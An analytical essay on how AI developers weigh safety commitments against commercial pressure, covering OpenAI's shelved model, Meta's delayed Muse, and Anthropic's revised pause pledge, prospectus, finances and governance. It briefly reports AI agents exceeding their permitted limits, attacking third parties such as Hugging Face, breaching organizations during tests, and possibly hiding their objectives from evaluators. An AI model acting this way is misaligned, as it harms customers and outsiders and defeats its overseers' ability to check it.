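OpenAI made a more expensive decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and kept selling the older version of Astra. By late October, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, already expected version 6.2 of both models. OpenAI probably gave up a few months' sales of one product, when those sales would have been worth a great deal.

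The fault would have hurt paying customers. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy one database does not want it to change the others, and would probably stop using an agent that did. An agent that ignores its limits can also attack third parties, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But even if the company cared only about its customers, it had a strong commercial reason to hold back this model.

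Meta's delay is harder to assess. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and his argument is stronger if companies delay dangerous models without being told to. Without knowing how long the delay lasted or what Meta's tests found, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was held back for safety or was late for ordinary reasons.

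Anthropic described the measures it had taken in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during tests. It halted hacking tests run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments. Stopping the tests prevented further accidents but also left Anthropic with less information about what its models could do, so it partly traded one kind of safety for another.

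On 9 November Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organizations vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic didn't wait for someone to misuse the model before adding this restriction, which protects third parties. Restricting one version is also much cheaper than withholding the model, since Anthropic can still sell to both ordinary and vetted customers.

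The release came two months after Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* calls it Anthropic's first frontier release since then and reports the company's assurance that the models had passed rigorous safety tests. But Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's appeal, and thezvi rated that model clearly the best on the market. Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down together, so Anthropic did not break a promise by continuing, but it did show that it would not slow down before its competitors.

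### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. From 2023, it committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, even if it had to stop before its competitors. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

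The economic models of a shared catastrophe give this reasoning some support. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment to move slowly also slows competitors, and Anthropic gave up that influence. The new rule also removes the duty to pause when pausing would do the company the most harm. In a close race, a company that stopped for a month could lose its place, which is unlikely if it is far ahead.

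The new framework took effect the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and within the week the company had refused to change its contract with the Pentagon. It therefore gave up one costly commitment and kept another at almost the same time. It may have done so because it had less to lose by refusing the Pentagon than by pausing training for a long time. The Pentagon business was worth a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue, although the government's retaliation threatened much more, while during a long pause the company could have fallen behind its competitors.

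OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust the requirements in its own framework if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. That limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall, but the limit depends on how weak the least careful competitor's safeguards are.

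Developers also have to divide computing power between safety research and products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything close to that share. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. If the sources were right, the promise had failed within a year, and no public incident or outside pressure explains why.

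### Scoring the promises

Sixteen companies eventually signed a set of voluntary commitments that the White House first announced in July 2023, which included testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

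These scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit. It may have good reasons for saying nothing, since describing its defences could help thieves. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check this promise than that the companies have broken it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Others joined later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored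 52%. Most frameworks did not specify how much risk was too much or at what point the company would stop. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, and its decision to pause only if it had a lead over competitors is hard to reconcile with them.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, but a panel of independent experts does the grading, using evidence on each company's testing, safeguards, governance and openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or lower. No company scored above a D on preparing for systems that could threaten human survival.

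Anthropic's top grade came less than three months before it dropped its pledge to pause. An index can record a company's current promises but can't show whether the company will keep them when doing so becomes expensive. A company can also seek a better grade by publishing a longer framework at little cost, much as a restaurant could improve its grade by cleaning its toilet while still keeping its food too warm.

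*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities had published since 2020. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products already on sale, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, and manipulative features. The researchers attribute this to commercial incentives, because such studies could produce evidence against a company's own products. But the universities' figure was only 6%, and they had no products to protect, so the shortage of such research must have another cause as well. The researchers point out that academics cannot get the data they would need.

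### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that plans to sell shares must tell investors how it could lose money, and it risks a lawsuit if it leaves out something important. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 has more than 90 pages on risks, including the danger that AI could end humanity. Such warnings are weak evidence of the company's sincerity, because lawyers advise every company to list whatever might go wrong. The commitments Anthropic makes in the prospectus are more useful evidence.

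Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' returns, but they are not required to put it first. Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes.

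Anthropic also told investors that it would not slow down alone. According to thezvi, it will let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but it thinks that slowing development must involve the whole industry. Thezvi also interprets the prospectus as playing down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up to reduce it. Anthropic's business plan depends on using its models to build better ones, and the company claims that it would otherwise lose to its competitors. Yet it warns that this could make progress too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard new models.

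On listing day Amodei made a stronger promise, that Anthropic would take as long as it needed in training and releasing its systems to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as Hindustan Times reported. The statement does not mention waiting for competitors. But Anthropic decides when it is confident enough, and the company warns in its prospectus that it may become less able to measure whether models are safe as they learn to hide their objectives, according to Nolan. A company could keep this promise and still release a dangerous model because its tests had missed the problem.

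Anthropic's prospectus describes reputation largely as the economic theory would predict. It warns that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company might also have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" if it discovers a dangerous ability after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Anthropic also doubts that the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. This is Shavell's problem on a much larger scale, because neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay for the worst harm it might do.

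The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing treat third parties mainly as a possible expense. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company covers AI's risks to its shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the omission does not prove that Anthropic ignores other people. But Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, and Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's statements on this subject describe effort instead of results. He proposes adding a second document on risks to the public.

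### Whether Anthropic could afford to stop

Anthropic has agreed to pay $900.9 billion for computing and other infrastructure, with some payments due as late as 2045. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, or about $194 million a day. Much of the money is due whether or not the company uses the computers. During an 11-day pause in training, Anthropic would owe about $2.1 billion and get less for it, unless it could use the idle machines to serve customers.

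Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, so the year's bill would equal 87% of revenue if sales stopped growing. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its contracts therefore put it under pressure to keep growing, even though no shareholder can force it to.

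Anthropic also held about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised roughly another $100 billion in November. Together these would cover about three years of computing bills at next year's rate. Amodei's claim that the listing made Anthropic better able to resist pressure is therefore plausible in the short run. A pause of several months would not bankrupt the company, but a lasting loss of customers to a faster competitor might.

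### Who could stop a launch

Public shareholders will have at most 49.9% of the votes at Anthropic. A single special share gives the seven founders the other 50.1% on ordinary matters. They keep that share until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Investors therefore cannot vote out directors for delaying a model.

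This arrangement protects the founders whether they want to slow down or speed up. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing and kept a stake worth about $23 billion, according to Bond's *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2.3 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to avoid delays, but a founder may still want a higher share price in order to give more to good causes.

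The trustees are supposed to prevent this, but according to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Many employees own shares, so they would lose money if the trustees stopped a valuable product. But they may also know more than anyone about the product's dangers, and some joined because of the company's purpose. It is unclear whether the money or these other concerns would matter more to them. The Trust has never publicly tried to stop a launch against the founders' wishes.

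OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. The business is also a public benefit corporation, and since October 2025 a non-profit foundation has controlled it by appointing its directors. The foundation then owned about 26% of the company. An agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) nevertheless called Anthropic's status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, and suggested it might lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares.

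OpenAI's history suggests that formal powers may fail when a company's staff oppose their use. In November 2023 the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The board had not cited a dangerous product, so this was not a direct test of whether directors could stop one. But the board had the legal power to dismiss him and could not keep him out once employees and investors objected. Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressure, since its employees have an even more valuable company to protect.

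A company's legal form may determine who is allowed to choose safety, but we can't predict from it whether they will. Most of the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the business, which makes it harder for the foundation to act as an independent check. Meta has no public purpose in its charter, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes, yet it delayed Muse.

### Marketing or conviction

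Sceptics see the leading developers' talk of danger as a way to win trust, capital and favourable rules. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) linked the September warnings to the upcoming share listings and the US midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's work on geopolitics, argued in the article that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic also emphasizes safety to attract business customers, so its reputation for caution earns it money.

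Amodei thinks commercial success is part of the company's aim, and on listing day he repeated his hope for a race to the top. On this view, profitable safety measures are better than unprofitable ones because competitors have a reason to copy them. The profit does not show that the company is insincere.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere or promoting itself. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had called for regulation for several years, and its founders left OpenAI over safety long before they had shares to sell to the public. But a company can sincerely hold a belief and still choose a convenient time to advertise it. The prospectus doesn't clearly support either explanation. If investors paid extra for caution, Anthropic would have had reason to stress the costs it would bear for safety, but Mowshowitz thinks it did the opposite, which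 suggests that caution appeals more to customers and officials than to shareholders.

A company shows much better evidence of conviction when it accepts losses for strangers' benefit before anyone complains than when it pauses after a scandal. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons is an example, and the restrictions on Mythos are a less impressive one. Even these could have been marketing if the company expected to gain more customers than it lost, but it could hardly have counted on that in February, when it faced threats to its whole business. However, Anthropic removed its promise to pause when keeping it might soon have become expensive, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given up its place at the frontier to reduce a risk.

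This record also leaves out decisions that nobody announced, so a developer may get no credit for delaying a model after a worrying test and no blame for ignoring the result. The evaluators Anthropic has agreed to let inside could see both kinds of decision. If a model failed a safety test a week before its planned launch, and a competitor was about to release a better one, they could report whether Anthropic delayed the launch.
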